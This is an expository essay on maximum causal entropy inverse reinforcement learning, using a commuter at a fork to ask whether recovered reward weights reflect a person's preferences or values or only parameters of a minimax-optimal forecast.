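# Whether rewards recovered by minimax-optimal prediction can be read as a person's values

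## The prediction problem and the weights it produces

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the function is often the hard part, and IRL lets an analyst start from demonstrations instead. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that people walk and drive easily but would find it difficult to specify a reward function for either.

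Gleave and Toyer call maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE IRL) the most popular formulation of IRL. It goes back to Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An analyst uses it to fit a set of weights to a record of someone's actions and forecast what the person will do next. No other forecast is guaranteed to do better in the worst case that the known facts allow. The weights look like a description of what the person wants, but whether this guarantee about the forecast supports that reading depends on what the method computes.

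### A commuter at a fork

A commuter drives to work every weekday and, at one fork, can turn off through a park or stay on the direct road. An analyst who has watched for many weeks finds that the commuter takes the park turn on four mornings in five.

The commuter is the demonstrator, the person whose behavior the analyst observes. A state is a situation in which the demonstrator has to act, and each week has five, from "at the fork on Monday" to "at the fork on Friday". An action is an option in a state, here the park turn or the direct road. The dynamics give the probability that an action in one state leads to a given next state. They are trivial here, since Tuesday follows Monday whichever road the commuter takes. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

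A feature is a property of a state or action that the analyst chooses to measure. The commuter example has one feature, "the trip passes through the park", which equals 1 for the park turn and 0 for the direct road. The feature expectation is the feature's average total over the demonstrator's behavior, which here is 0.8 per morning, or 4 per working week. The reward function is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the feature values of action a in state s and θ lists the reward weights. With one feature there is only one weight, so a park trip gets a reward of θ and a direct trip gets 0.

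Real applications have the same parts, but more of each. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted an earlier version of the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns.

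### What the forecast has to match

MCE IRL requires only that a policy match the demonstrator's feature expectations, a requirement that comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004). Suppose a park trip is worth w to the commuter, and nobody else knows w. A policy that takes the turn 80% of the time earns an average of 0.8w per morning, exactly what the commuter earns, whatever w is. So if the demonstrator's true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a policy that matches the feature expectations also matches the demonstrator's performance, and the analyst doesn't need to know the true weights.

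Matching expectations alone does not determine the forecast, because very different policies can have the same expectations. For example, three commuters might each average four trips through the park per week. One goes through the park from Monday to Thursday and takes the direct road on Friday. Another tosses a weighted coin at the fork each morning. The third tosses the same coin on Sunday night and drives the same way all week.

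Assuming a perfectly rational commuter does not help either. If w is positive, the best policy takes the turn every morning, and if w is negative, it never does. A rate of 80% is optimal only when w is zero, in which case every rate is optimal. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues described this as the usual situation, where no truly optimal policy achieves the observed feature counts but many random ones do.

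They resolved the ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes set out in 1957. Among all probability distributions that fit the known facts, the principle selects the least committed one, and entropy is the measure of how uncommitted a distribution is. For a sequence of actions, the relevant quantity is causal entropy:

H(π) = E[ −Σₜ ln πₜ(Aₜ | Sₜ) ]

Here Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the average is over the behavior that policy π produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. An event with probability 1/e, about 37%, has one nat of surprise. The commuter's weighted coin has an entropy of about 0.50 nats per morning, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin and zero for a fixed habit.

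"Causal" means that the formula conditions each action only on what is known so far. A commuter choosing a road on Monday knows Monday's traffic but not Tuesday's. Ignoring this limit leads to bad forecasts when outcomes are partly random. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent who can take a long, sure path to a goal or a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. In such a case, ordinary maximum entropy forecasts the behavior of someone who counts on good luck. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated chase among three agents on a four-by-four grid, and the causal version consistently predicted the agents' later moves better. The two approaches coincide when actions have certain outcomes, as at the commuter's fork.

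The MCE IRL problem is then:

maximize H(π) over all policies π, subject to F(π) = f̃

F(π) denotes the feature expectations that π produces under the known dynamics, and f̃ denotes those of the demonstrator. The problem contains no reward function. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the method to large populations of interacting agents, explicitly uses the principle instead of "estimating the reward directly".

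### Where the weights enter

The reward appears when the analyst solves the problem. The standard technique for maximizing something under a constraint attaches a number to each constraint and adds the violation, multiplied by that number, to the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(F(π) − f̃)

The numbers θ are dual variables, also called Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature. For any fixed θ, the analyst finds the policy that maximizes Λ and calls the maximum g(θ). The analyst then looks for the θ that minimizes g(θ). At that θ, the maximizing policy satisfies the constraint.

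Since f̃ is constant, the inner step amounts to maximizing H(π) + θ·F(π). The second term is the expected total of θ·φ(s, a), which has the form of an expected reward. An agent who wanted that reward, and also got a bonus for acting unpredictably, would solve the same problem.

Dual variables can also be read as prices, as in economics. The weight on a feature is the rate at which the highest attainable entropy falls as the required expectation of that feature rises. If the commuter's park rate rose from 80% to 81%, the highest attainable entropy would fall by about 0.014 nats, close to one hundredth of the weight the method assigns to the park.

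Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives the policy in a form that a computer can work out backward from the last step:

Qₜ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + E[ Vₜ₊₁(s′) | s, a ]

Vₜ(s) = ln Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a | s) = exp( Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) )

Q is the value of taking action a in state s: the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state s′. V is the value of being in a state, and it equals zero after the last step. The softmax policy picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q, so better actions are more likely but none is certain. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum turns the first two lines into value iteration, Bellman's procedure for finding an optimal policy. Because of this resemblance, Gleave and Toyer write that one is "(somewhat) justified" in interpreting θ as the weights of a reward function.

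For the commuter, the recursion starts on Friday, when the park turn has Q = θ, the direct road has Q = 0, and V = ln(exp θ + 1). On Thursday both actions gain Friday's V, so it cancels out, and the same happens on every earlier day. The probability of the park turn is therefore exp θ / (exp θ + 1) each morning. Setting this to 0.8 gives exp θ = 4, so **θ = ln 4, about 1.386**. The cancellation depends on today's route having no effect on the next day. If potholes on the park road sometimes put the car in the garage for a day, the two actions would affect the next day differently, and the weight would have to account for that.

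In larger problems nobody can solve for θ by hand, so an algorithm adjusts it step by step. It might start from θ = 0, which gives the park turn a probability of 50%. The recorded rate is 80%, so the algorithm raises θ in response to the gap of 0.3. It then recomputes the policy and repeats until the gap closes. Gleave and Toyer show that these steps also increase the likelihood of the observed behavior, so the final θ is the maximum-likelihood estimate for someone who follows a softmax policy.

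The derivation requires that some policy can reach the observed feature expectations and that every action has a probability above zero. A commuter who took the park turn every morning would break the second condition, since the formula gives a probability of 1 only as θ grows without limit. Gleave and Toyer add that the problem is not convex in general when written in terms of policies, although the usual method for convex problems still gives the solution above. They also note that the maximum-entropy justification no longer applies if an analyst replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear reward, such as a neural network, although maximum-likelihood fitting still appears to work well in practice.

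The weight is also not unique, because other reward functions produce the same forecast. Some of these differ from the recovered reward by potential shaping, which moves reward between states without changing the policy.

### A game between a forecaster and an adversary

The minimax theorem justifies maximizing entropy as a way to limit how badly a forecast can go wrong, so the choice need not rest on a preference for modest assumptions.

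The measure of error is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives the park turn 80%. If the commuter takes it, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22 nats. If the commuter stays on the direct road, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61 nats. With four park mornings in five, the average is about 0.50. Other forecasts do worse against the same commuter, and overconfidence costs the most:

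| Probability forecast for the park turn | Expected log loss per morning (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.54 |
| 99% | 0.93 |
| 100% | infinite |

Now let the forecaster face an adversary. The forecaster first announces a policy P as the forecast. The adversary then chooses how the demonstrator really behaves, and may pick any behavior P̃ that has the observed feature expectations under the known dynamics. The adversary wants the expected loss to be as large as possible, and the forecaster wants it small. A forecast is minimax-optimal if it attains

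min over P, max over P̃, of E[ −Σₜ ln P(Aₜ | Sₜ) ]

where the average runs over the adversary's behavior P̃. Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 that the maximum causal entropy policy does so. Their printed formula lacks the minus sign; Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include it and prove a version that covers a wider class of entropies.

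On a single morning the adversary has no choice, because an average of 0.8 on a yes-or-no feature fixes the probability at 80%. Over a week it can choose between different patterns with the same feature expectation. Suppose a forecaster has a hunch that the direct-road day is always Friday, and gives 99% to the park turn from Monday to Thursday and 99% to the direct road on Friday. If the hunch is right, the loss for the whole week is 0.05 nats. If the direct-road day is Monday instead, the forecaster is wrong on both Monday and Friday and loses about 9.2 nats. A forecaster who gives the park turn 80% every morning loses 2.50 nats in both cases, or 0.50 per morning, because a forecast of this form has the same average loss against every demonstrator with those feature expectations.

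Mai and colleagues sketch a proof in two steps. In the first, the adversary moves before the forecaster. The best forecast of a known behavior is that behavior itself, and its expected loss equals the behavior's entropy, so the adversary does best by choosing the behavior with the highest entropy. The second step reverses the order of moves. Because the loss is convex in the forecast and concave in the behavior, von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order doesn't affect the outcome. The policy with the highest causal entropy is therefore also the safest forecast. For the commuter, the highest attainable entropy, the smallest value of g(θ) and the worst-case loss are all 0.50 nats per morning.

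The general result is older than IRL. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, described a game in which an observer chooses a code for transmitting observations and nature chooses a distribution from a permitted set. The observer's loss is the average code length. Topsøe proved that if the set is convex and its entropies have a finite least upper bound, that bound is the value of the game, and the observer has exactly one optimal code. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extended the link between entropy and worst-case loss from log loss to general loss functions. Ziebart and colleagues extended the log-loss result to sequential decisions.

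Grünwald and Dawid took a "philosophically neutral stance" on whether anyone ought to maximize entropy, and noted that minimax reasoning has its own problems. A forecaster with good grounds for the Friday hunch loses a lot of accuracy by guarding against a worst-case commuter who probably does not exist.

The guarantee also depends on the features and dynamics the analyst specifies. A second feature, "the trip passes through the park on a Friday", would have let the record rule out many of the adversary's options and made the forecast sharper. But adding features freely can make the forecast worse. In *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Chen and Ziebart (2013) applied the same argument to forecasting how a system responds to control. They warned that too many constraints lead to overfitting when data are scarce, while constraints that are too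 loose predict poorly. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) points out that if the analyst's model of the dynamics differs from the demonstrator's real environment, the forecaster and the adversary choose from a different set of behaviors, so the worst-case loss changes too.

### Three claims in the word "reward"

The method assigns 1.386 to a park trip and 0 to a direct one. Calling these numbers "the commuter's reward function" could mean any of three things.

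The most modest claim is that a softmax policy with these weights predicts the commuter's choices well. Anyone can check this by recording more mornings and adding up the log loss. The method's inventors often describe it in terms of prediction. In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that utilities in their model "should be interpreted as potentials", meaning scores used to compute the probabilities of decisions. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) calls the method "a predictive solution for inverse optimal control".

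A stronger claim is that the commuter prefers the park trip to the direct one, meaning that the commuter ranks it higher. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern in a person's choices. If it is, the claim could be false of a commuter who would rather take the direct road but turns into the park on most mornings out of inattention. The literature on IRL also makes claims of this kind. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the taxi data, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wrote that their approach models "the reasons for actions rather than the actions themselves". A recent review is titled *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Inferring Preferences and Beliefs From Human Behavior* (2026).

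The strongest of the three claims is about value: on reflection, the commuter endorses going through the park as good or important. A person can prefer something without valuing it in this sense. Suppose the park road passes a betting shop. The commuter looks forward to stopping there each morning but, thinking it over in the evening, wishes the habit would end. The forecast and the ranking would both be right about this commuter, but the claim about value would be wrong. The literature has examples of this claim too. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its aim in the title. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, begin from the need for AI systems to act in accordance with "our values and preferences", then present IRL as a way to infer the preferences from behavior.

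The same paper can move between these claims within a few pages. In one of their 2010 tests, Ziebart and colleagues modeled a simulated mechanic diagnosing a car that will not start. They measured how well the model predicted the mechanic's next action, and it beat a simple frequency-based model that had ten times as much training data. The features were the cost to the owner, the profit to the mechanic and the time each step takes, and they remarked that "a less ethical mechanic" might seek personal profit. A reader could therefore take the fitted weights as a description of the mechanic's character, which the test did not measure.

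The minimax theorem concerns only the first claim. It shows that no forecast of the commuter's behavior has a smaller worst-case loss than the one built on the weight 1.386, given what the analyst measured. Does this result give any reason to believe that the commuter prefers or values the park?

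## The case for reading recovered rewards as the demonstrator's preferences

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, meant the recovered reward to describe something real. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they proposed the method partly for "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system", with human and animal learning in mind. They also wanted to use recovered rewards to train artificial agents to act well in the same domain. They thought a reward function often describes behavior more compactly than a policy does, and called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

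A reward can be much simpler than the behavior it explains. In chess, the reward has three values (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), while a policy has to cover every position. The Pittsburgh taxi study likewise needed only 22 features to model drivers' decisions. One natural explanation for why so few features account for so many decisions is that the drivers care about something close to what those features measure. This argument doesn't apply to the commuter at the fork, where a single weight stands in for a single probability. It also can't show which reward is the real one, because many reward functions fit the same behavior, as Ng and Russell acknowledged from the start.

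### A commuter with hidden reasons

The main argument comes from structural econometrics, a branch of economics that infers people's preferences and beliefs from their choices. Suppose a rational commuter takes one road on 80% of mornings and another on the remaining 20%. Economists explain this split by saying that the commuter has reasons the analyst cannot see, such as running late or giving a colleague a lift. The commuter always takes the better road, but which road is better changes from day to day, so the choices look random to the analyst.

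A random utility model makes this idea precise. The version that matters here goes back to McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Each option a has a total value of Q(a) + ε(a). Q(a) is the part that the analyst can describe, and ε(a), called a shock, is the part that only the chooser sees. For the commuter, Q is θ for the park turn and 0 for the direct road. The shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme value distribution, which has a single peak and a long tail to the right. Apart from a constant that centers the shocks on zero, its formula is:

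P(ε ≤ x) = exp( −exp(−x) )

The probability that every option's total stays below x is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(best total ≤ x) = Πₐ exp( −exp(Q(a) − x) ) = exp( −exp(V − x) ), where V = ln Σₐ exp Q(a)

The total value of the best option therefore follows the same distribution as a single shock, moved up by V. To find the probability that option a is the best, let x be its total value, require every other option to fall below x, and integrate over x:

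P(a is best) = ∫ exp(Q(a) − x) · exp( −exp(V − x) ) dx = exp( Q(a) − V )

This is the softmax policy, so a park rate of 80% again gives a weight of 1.386. With only two options, the derivation is shorter. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a University of Chicago handout, notes that the difference between two such shocks follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of the park turn is the probability that this difference is smaller than θ.

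On this account, the weight measures the park's average advantage to the commuter over the direct road, relative to the spread of the hidden reasons. The difference between two shocks from the hidden reasons has a standard deviation of about 1.81, and the park's average advantage is roughly three-quarters of that. The commuter prefers the park on average, but on one morning in five the hidden reasons outweigh that preference.

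### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) extended the argument to choices with later consequences. It studied how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to give each bus a rebuilt engine. Each replacement cost about $8,000, but waiting raised the risk of a breakdown on the road. The records covered 162 buses over about ten years. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 80,000 to nearly 390,000, so mileage alone could not explain his decisions.

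Maintenance specialists usually start from known costs and work out the best replacement schedule. Rust described the study as solving the "inverse" problem of inferring the costs from the schedule. For example, replacing an engine cost about 25% more on the newer buses than on the 1975 ones, yet Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust concluded that running costs presumably rose faster with mileage on the newer buses. This inference depends on Zurcher having weighed the costs sensibly. If he had merely been more careful with new vehicles, the early replacements would not be evidence about running costs.

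In the formal model, the chooser sees the current shocks, picks the option with the highest total, and takes account of the future. Three assumptions make the model tractable. Shocks add to the reward, they have the Gumbel distribution, and today's shocks carry no information about tomorrow's once the next state is known. The expected value of being in a state, before the shocks arrive, is then

Vₜ(s) = E[ maxₐ ( Qₜ(s, a) + ε(a) ) ] = ln Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a)

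The value of an action, excluding its own shock, is still the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. With a reward of θ·φ(s, a), this gives the same recursion as in MCE IRL. Economists usually discount later rewards by multiplying the next state's value by a factor below 1.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, in infinite-horizon discounted problems, two different agents with the same reward function have the same Q-function and policy. One agent maximizes reward plus Gumbel shocks with mean zero and standard scale. The other sees no shocks and maximizes reward plus the entropy of its own policy. Their recorded states and actions therefore have the same distribution. Changing the mean of the shocks would shift every Q-value by the same constant and leave the policy unchanged.

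Fitting θ by MCE IRL is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of an economic model of choice, so standard statistical theory gives a margin of error for the estimate. If the commuter goes through the park on 80 of 100 recorded mornings, the standard error is 0.25 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. If the model is right, this interval is for how much the commuter favors the park.

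Rust restates the case with Pranjal Rawat in the 2026 survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call MCE IRL "nearly isomorphic" to the economists' model and describe both fields as inferring a reward presumed to govern the behavior of rational experts. Economists want that reward because, unlike a summary of behavior, it lets them judge who gains and who loses from a change. In one of the survey's examples, economists recovered Danish car buyers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars. They then calculated that lowering car taxes and raising the gasoline tax would leave most citizens better off. That calculation makes sense only if the recovered numbers measure something that matters to the buyers.

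The softmax formula alone doesn't establish that recovered rewards are the demonstrator's preferences. McFadden (1976) observed in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the formula "can be used (misused)" without reference to a theory of choice. In lecture notes on the same family of models, the statistician Germán Rodríguez explains that an analyst may interpret a coefficient as an effect on the odds of a choice or on the underlying utility. The commuter's 1.386 is the logarithm of four-to-one odds under either interpretation, but reading it as a preference requires the theory of hidden reasons.

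### What the entropy term stands for

The Lagrangian in MCE IRL adds entropy to expected reward. If the recovered reward describes the commuter's preferences, the entropy term should describe something about the commuter too.

In the random utility model, entropy is the average hidden part of the reward, or shock, on the road the commuter chooses. The commuter takes the shocks into account when choosing, so the shock on the chosen road tends to be favorable. Its average is −ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability of choosing that road. This is 0.22 on park mornings and 1.61 on direct-road mornings, because the commuter avoids the park only for a strong reason. The average over all mornings is 0.50, which is the entropy of the commuter's policy. The figures for the two kinds of morning also equal the forecaster's log loss on them, so on this account the commuter had an unusually good reason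 for the choices that surprise the analyst.

IRL researchers often describe entropy as something the demonstrator wants for its own sake. Gleave and Toyer write of a demonstrator who gets a bonus for "randomising between actions". A commuter of this kind has no special reason to avoid the park on any given morning. Taking the direct road one time in five lowers the average park reward by 0.28, and the commuter accepts this loss in exchange for 0.50 of entropy. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, since the usual assumption is that a policy matters only for the rewards it brings. Serving unpredictably does win a tennis player points, but only because the opponent is trying to guess the serve, and nobody is trying to guess the commuter's route.

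Gleave and Toyer also say that the bonus lets the algorithm treat poor choices as random mistakes. That is a different idea, because a mistake brings the person no benefit. Rawat and Rust point out that an older method, Bayesian IRL, handles mistakes differently, using the softmax formula for the current choice but leaving entropy out of the value of the future. This makes no difference at the commuter's fork, since today's road does not affect tomorrow.

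The distinction matters as soon as someone wants to help the commuter. Suppose the city closes the direct road, so that every trip goes through the park:

| Why the commuter sometimes takes the direct road | Average value per morning before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasons make it the better road that day | 1.61 | 1.39 | −0.22 |
| The commuter enjoys being unpredictable | 1.61 | 1.39 | −0.22 |
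| The commuter makes mistakes | 1.11 | 1.39 | +0.28 |

The closure hurts a commuter who has hidden reasons and one who has a taste for variety, but it helps one who makes mistakes. All three take the park turn on 80% of mornings and get the same weight of 1.386. Kang notes that no record of states and actions, however long, can distinguish hidden shocks from a taste for entropy.

Economists have another account, rational inattention, in which entropy measures the effort of gathering information. Perhaps the commuter would always take the better road if identifying it took no effort. But checking traffic is a nuisance, so the commuter does it only as much as seems worthwhile and sometimes picks the worse road. Rawat and Rust credit Matějka and McKay (2015) with showing that a person who gathers information optimally in this way also chooses according to a softmax formula. This result gives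 the entropy term a plausible psychological meaning without assuming that people like randomness, but it covers only a single choice. Over a sequence of choices, the commuter would learn from each trip, and the model would have to include the commuter's current beliefs about each road, which MCE IRL does not do.

### How people understand one another

Cognitive scientists have arrived at a similar method by studying how people routinely infer what others want from what they do. A colleague who sees the commuter turn into the park day after day will probably conclude that the commuter likes it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modeled this ability as "inverse planning", in which the observer has a rough model of how a person with given goals would act and works backward from the actions to the goals. Jara-Ettinger (2019) explicitly connected the idea to IRL. In related work, which Rawat and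 Rust also survey, an observer explains a person's actions by weighing the costs and rewards that person faces.

Defenders of the preference interpretation can use this work to argue that if people learn each other's preferences by inverting a model of planning, IRL formalizes a familiar and often successful practice. Anyone who rejects all such inferences would also have to doubt most of what people believe about their friends.

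However, the evidence is about observers. Even if a model perfectly describes how the colleague reaches a conclusion about the commuter, that conclusion can be wrong. The colleague also has more information than the analyst, including conversation, facial expressions and a lifetime of experience with other people. And some of the cognitive models are richer than MCE IRL because they infer the person's beliefs, which may be false, together with the person's goals.

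### What has to be true of the demonstrator

Several things must hold before an analyst can read 1.386 as the strength of the commuter's preference for the park.

1. The demonstrator maximizes. Each morning the commuter takes the road with the higher total value and, where today's choice affects later days, plans for that. Rust defended this assumption for Zurcher, who had over 20 years of experience in bus maintenance and a job to protect. A tired commuter may fall well short of it, and so may anyone with systematic biases.

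2. The shocks have the assumed form. They must be independent across roads and days, with a Gumbel distribution. If the hidden reasons instead followed a normal distribution with the same spread, the same 80% would imply a weight of 1.53. Independence matters even more when options resemble each other. Suppose the city builds a second direct road beside the first. The model forecasts that the park's share will fall from 80% to 67%, although a commuter who sees the two direct roads as interchangeable would still choose the park on 80% of mornings. Rawat and Rust call these assumptions restrictive and explain that economists adopt them largely to keep the computation manageable.

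3. The demonstrator's beliefs match the real dynamics. Suppose the park road does have potholes that can put the car in the garage. An analyst who knows this will infer that the commuter likes the park enough to accept the risk. If the commuter has never heard of the potholes, that inference exaggerates the preference. Economists call the assumption of accurate beliefs rational expectations. Rawat and Rust warn that newer IRL methods, which learn from recorded transitions without a model of the dynamics, still rely on it.

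4. The features include what matters to the demonstrator, and a weighted sum is the right way to combine them. If the commuter turns off because of the betting shop on the park road, the method still assigns the weight to the park.

5. The normalization is right. The analyst has set the value of the direct road to zero every day and has fixed the spread of the shocks at a standard size. Choices alone cannot confirm such conventions, because other reward functions predict the same behavior. Rawat and Rust describe the practice of fixing one action's reward in each state as "far from innocuous", since a wrong choice can distort the estimated rewards even when the model fits the behavior perfectly.

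The Zurcher study shows how demanding the list is even in a favorable case. Rust wanted to learn how much Zurcher worried about losing customers' goodwill after a breakdown, but could not separate that worry from the other costs of running an old engine without separate data on maintenance spending and breakdowns. The statistical results have held up well, though replicating the calculations does not test the assumptions behind them. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a replication that corrects discrepancies in the data processing, reports modest changes in the estimates and nearly identical results on whether Zurcher looked ahead.

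### What the minimax theorem adds to the case

The minimax theorem doesn't establish any of the five conditions. The adversary may choose any behavior that fits the known facts, whatever its cause. Suppose the commuter doesn't care about roads and tosses the weighted coin each morning. This commuter isn't maximizing anything and has no hidden reasons, but the 80% forecast is still minimax-optimal.

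The guarantee also holds when the other conditions fail. It depends on where actions really lead, not on what the commuter believes about potholes. Every trip through the park also passes the betting shop, so replacing "the trip passes through the park" with "the trip passes the betting shop" changes what the commuter supposedly likes without changing the forecast or its worst-case loss. And because the theorem is about policies, it gives no reason to prefer one reward function over another that yields the same policy.

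Assuming that the commuter maximizes would limit the adversary's options. The theorem does not make this assumption, so its guarantee covers a wide range of demonstrators and is not evidence that any particular one is a maximizer.

The argument about cautious forecasting and the argument about rational choice lead to the same formula because of a mathematical property of V = ln Σ exp Q. V is both the largest attainable sum of average Q and entropy and the average value of the best option when the shocks have a Gumbel distribution. With normally distributed shocks, the economists' theory of preference would be just as coherent, but in general it would lead to a different policy from the one that maximizes entropy. The match therefore depends on a distribution that economists chose largely for convenience, and it gives no independent support to the claim that the commuter prefers the park.

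## The case for reading the weights only as parameters of a forecast

The most cautious reading of the weight 1.386 is that it is a setting in the forecaster's model. A shopkeeper can fit a trend line to past sales and use its slope to forecast next month's without assuming that the slope describes what any customer wants. On the predictive reading, a reward weight has the same status. The main argument for this reading is that the proof of the worst-case guarantee uses no facts about the demonstrator except their feature expectations.

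### Why every matching behavior costs the forecaster the same

Suppose a forecaster announces the softmax policy π with weights θ. The loss at step t is −ln πₜ(Aₜ | Sₜ), which equals V minus Q. Writing out Q gives

−ln πₜ(Aₜ | Sₜ) = Vₜ(Sₜ) − θ·φ(Sₜ, Aₜ) − E[ Vₜ₊₁(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ, Aₜ ]

Now average both sides over some behavior P̃. This behavior has to obey the known dynamics, but it need not be a softmax policy, and it may depend on what happened on earlier days. The last term becomes the average value of the next state, with a minus sign. The loss at the next step starts with the same quantity, with a plus sign, so the two cancel when the forecaster adds up the steps. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. All the intermediate values disappear, and V is zero after the last step, which leaves

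E[ −Σₜ ln πₜ(Aₜ | Sₜ) ] = E[ V₁(S₁) ] − θ·F(P̃)

The first term depends only on where the sequence starts, and the second depends on behavior only through the feature expectations F(P̃). The forecaster therefore has the same expected loss against every behavior that matches the observed expectations f̃. For the commuter's week, V₁ is 5 ln 5, about 8.05, and θ·f̃ is 4 × 1.386, about 5.55. The expected loss is therefore 2.50 nats, whichever morning the commuter spends on the direct road.

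Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast with this property an equalizer rule. They show that the worst-case guarantee follows almost immediately for a single decision, and the same steps work for sequences. The softmax policy is one of the matching behaviors, so the common loss equals its entropy, 2.50 nats per week. The adversary can always choose that policy, and no forecast can have an expected loss against it below its entropy. Every other forecast therefore has a worst-case expected loss of at least 2.50 nats per week.

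The cancellation is exact only for averages over unlimited data. Gleave and Toyer, who use it to derive the likelihood of θ, point out that a finite record may not follow the dynamics exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this affects two ways of fitting the weights, maximizing the likelihood of the record and solving the min-max problem. With unlimited data, the two have the same objective. On a finite record, they still do if each action has only one possible outcome, as at the fork, but not if outcomes are random.

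### Four commuters with the same weight

Four people might each take the park route on four mornings in five for different reasons. The first likes parks and takes the direct road only when running late. The second doesn't care about either road and rolls a five-sided die each morning, taking the direct road on a five. The third drives through the park from Monday to Thursday out of habit and takes the direct road every Friday because of an errand. The fourth follows a navigation app, which recommends the park route 80% of the time.

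All four commuters average four park trips per week, so MCE IRL gives each of them a weight of 1.386. A forecaster who uses that weight loses 2.50 nats per week against each commuter. The guarantee is equally good for all four, although only the first clearly prefers the park.

They also differ in how much a better-informed forecaster could gain. Nobody can improve on the 80% forecast for the commuter with the die, but someone who knew about the errand could predict the third commuter without any loss.

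MCE IRL cannot distinguish the four because it uses only the feature expectations from the record. An analyst may still have good reason to guess that a particular commuter likes the park, since many people who regularly drive through one enjoy it. But the evidence for that guess is the 80% rate and general knowledge about people, and converting 80% into log odds of 1.386 adds no further evidence.

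*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that if an analyst places no restrictions on the reward function, any policy that gives every action some probability has a reward that fits it perfectly. The analyst can set each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. For the commuter, the park turn gets a reward of ln 0.8, about −0.22, and the direct road gets ln 0.2, about −1.61. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1, so V is zero and the softmax formula returns 80% and 20%. These "rewards" are the forecaster's log losses with the sign reversed. Since every such policy has a reward of this kind, finding one is no evidence that the demonstrator was pursuing anything. The paper adds that if the demonstrator did not choose as the model assumes, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not equal the demonstrator's own.

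This result doesn't apply when the analyst allows only a few features, because a reward limited to those features can fail to fit the behavior. The Pittsburgh taxi study modeled decisions across a whole road network with a short list of features, so a good fit is a discovery about drivers. On the predictive reading, the discovery is that drivers' choices vary in a regular way with features such as interstate mileage and left turns. Drivers' tastes could explain that regularity, but so could habit or training.

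### The weight as a price

Economists call the value of a Lagrange multiplier a shadow price. For a factory short of machine time, the shadow price of an hour is the extra profit that one more hour would bring. That figure depends on the factory's orders, staff and materials, so it isn't a property of the machine.

In MCE IRL, the weight prices the park rate in entropy. If the commuter's park rate is p, the highest attainable entropy per morning and its slope are

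h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

h′(p) = ln( (1 − p) / p )

At a park rate of 80%, the slope of the highest entropy is ln 0.25, or −1.386, and the weight is minus the slope, or 1.386. The highest entropy is also the forecaster's guaranteed loss, so the weight measures how fast that loss falls as the known park rate rises. This interpretation is complete without reference to what the commuter wants. At a rate of 50%, the slope and the weight are both zero.

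The park weight also depends on how the analyst divides the options. Suppose the direct road has two lanes and the analyst records each lane as a separate action. The commuter still takes the park turn on 80% of mornings. If the analyst hasn't measured how often the commuter uses each lane, entropy is highest when the two lanes share the other 20% equally. The park weight then becomes ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, although the commuter's choice of road has not changed. Grünwald and Dawid point out more generally that entropy depends on a base measure, which sets how much each outcome counts before any data arrive, so changing the base measure changes the problem.

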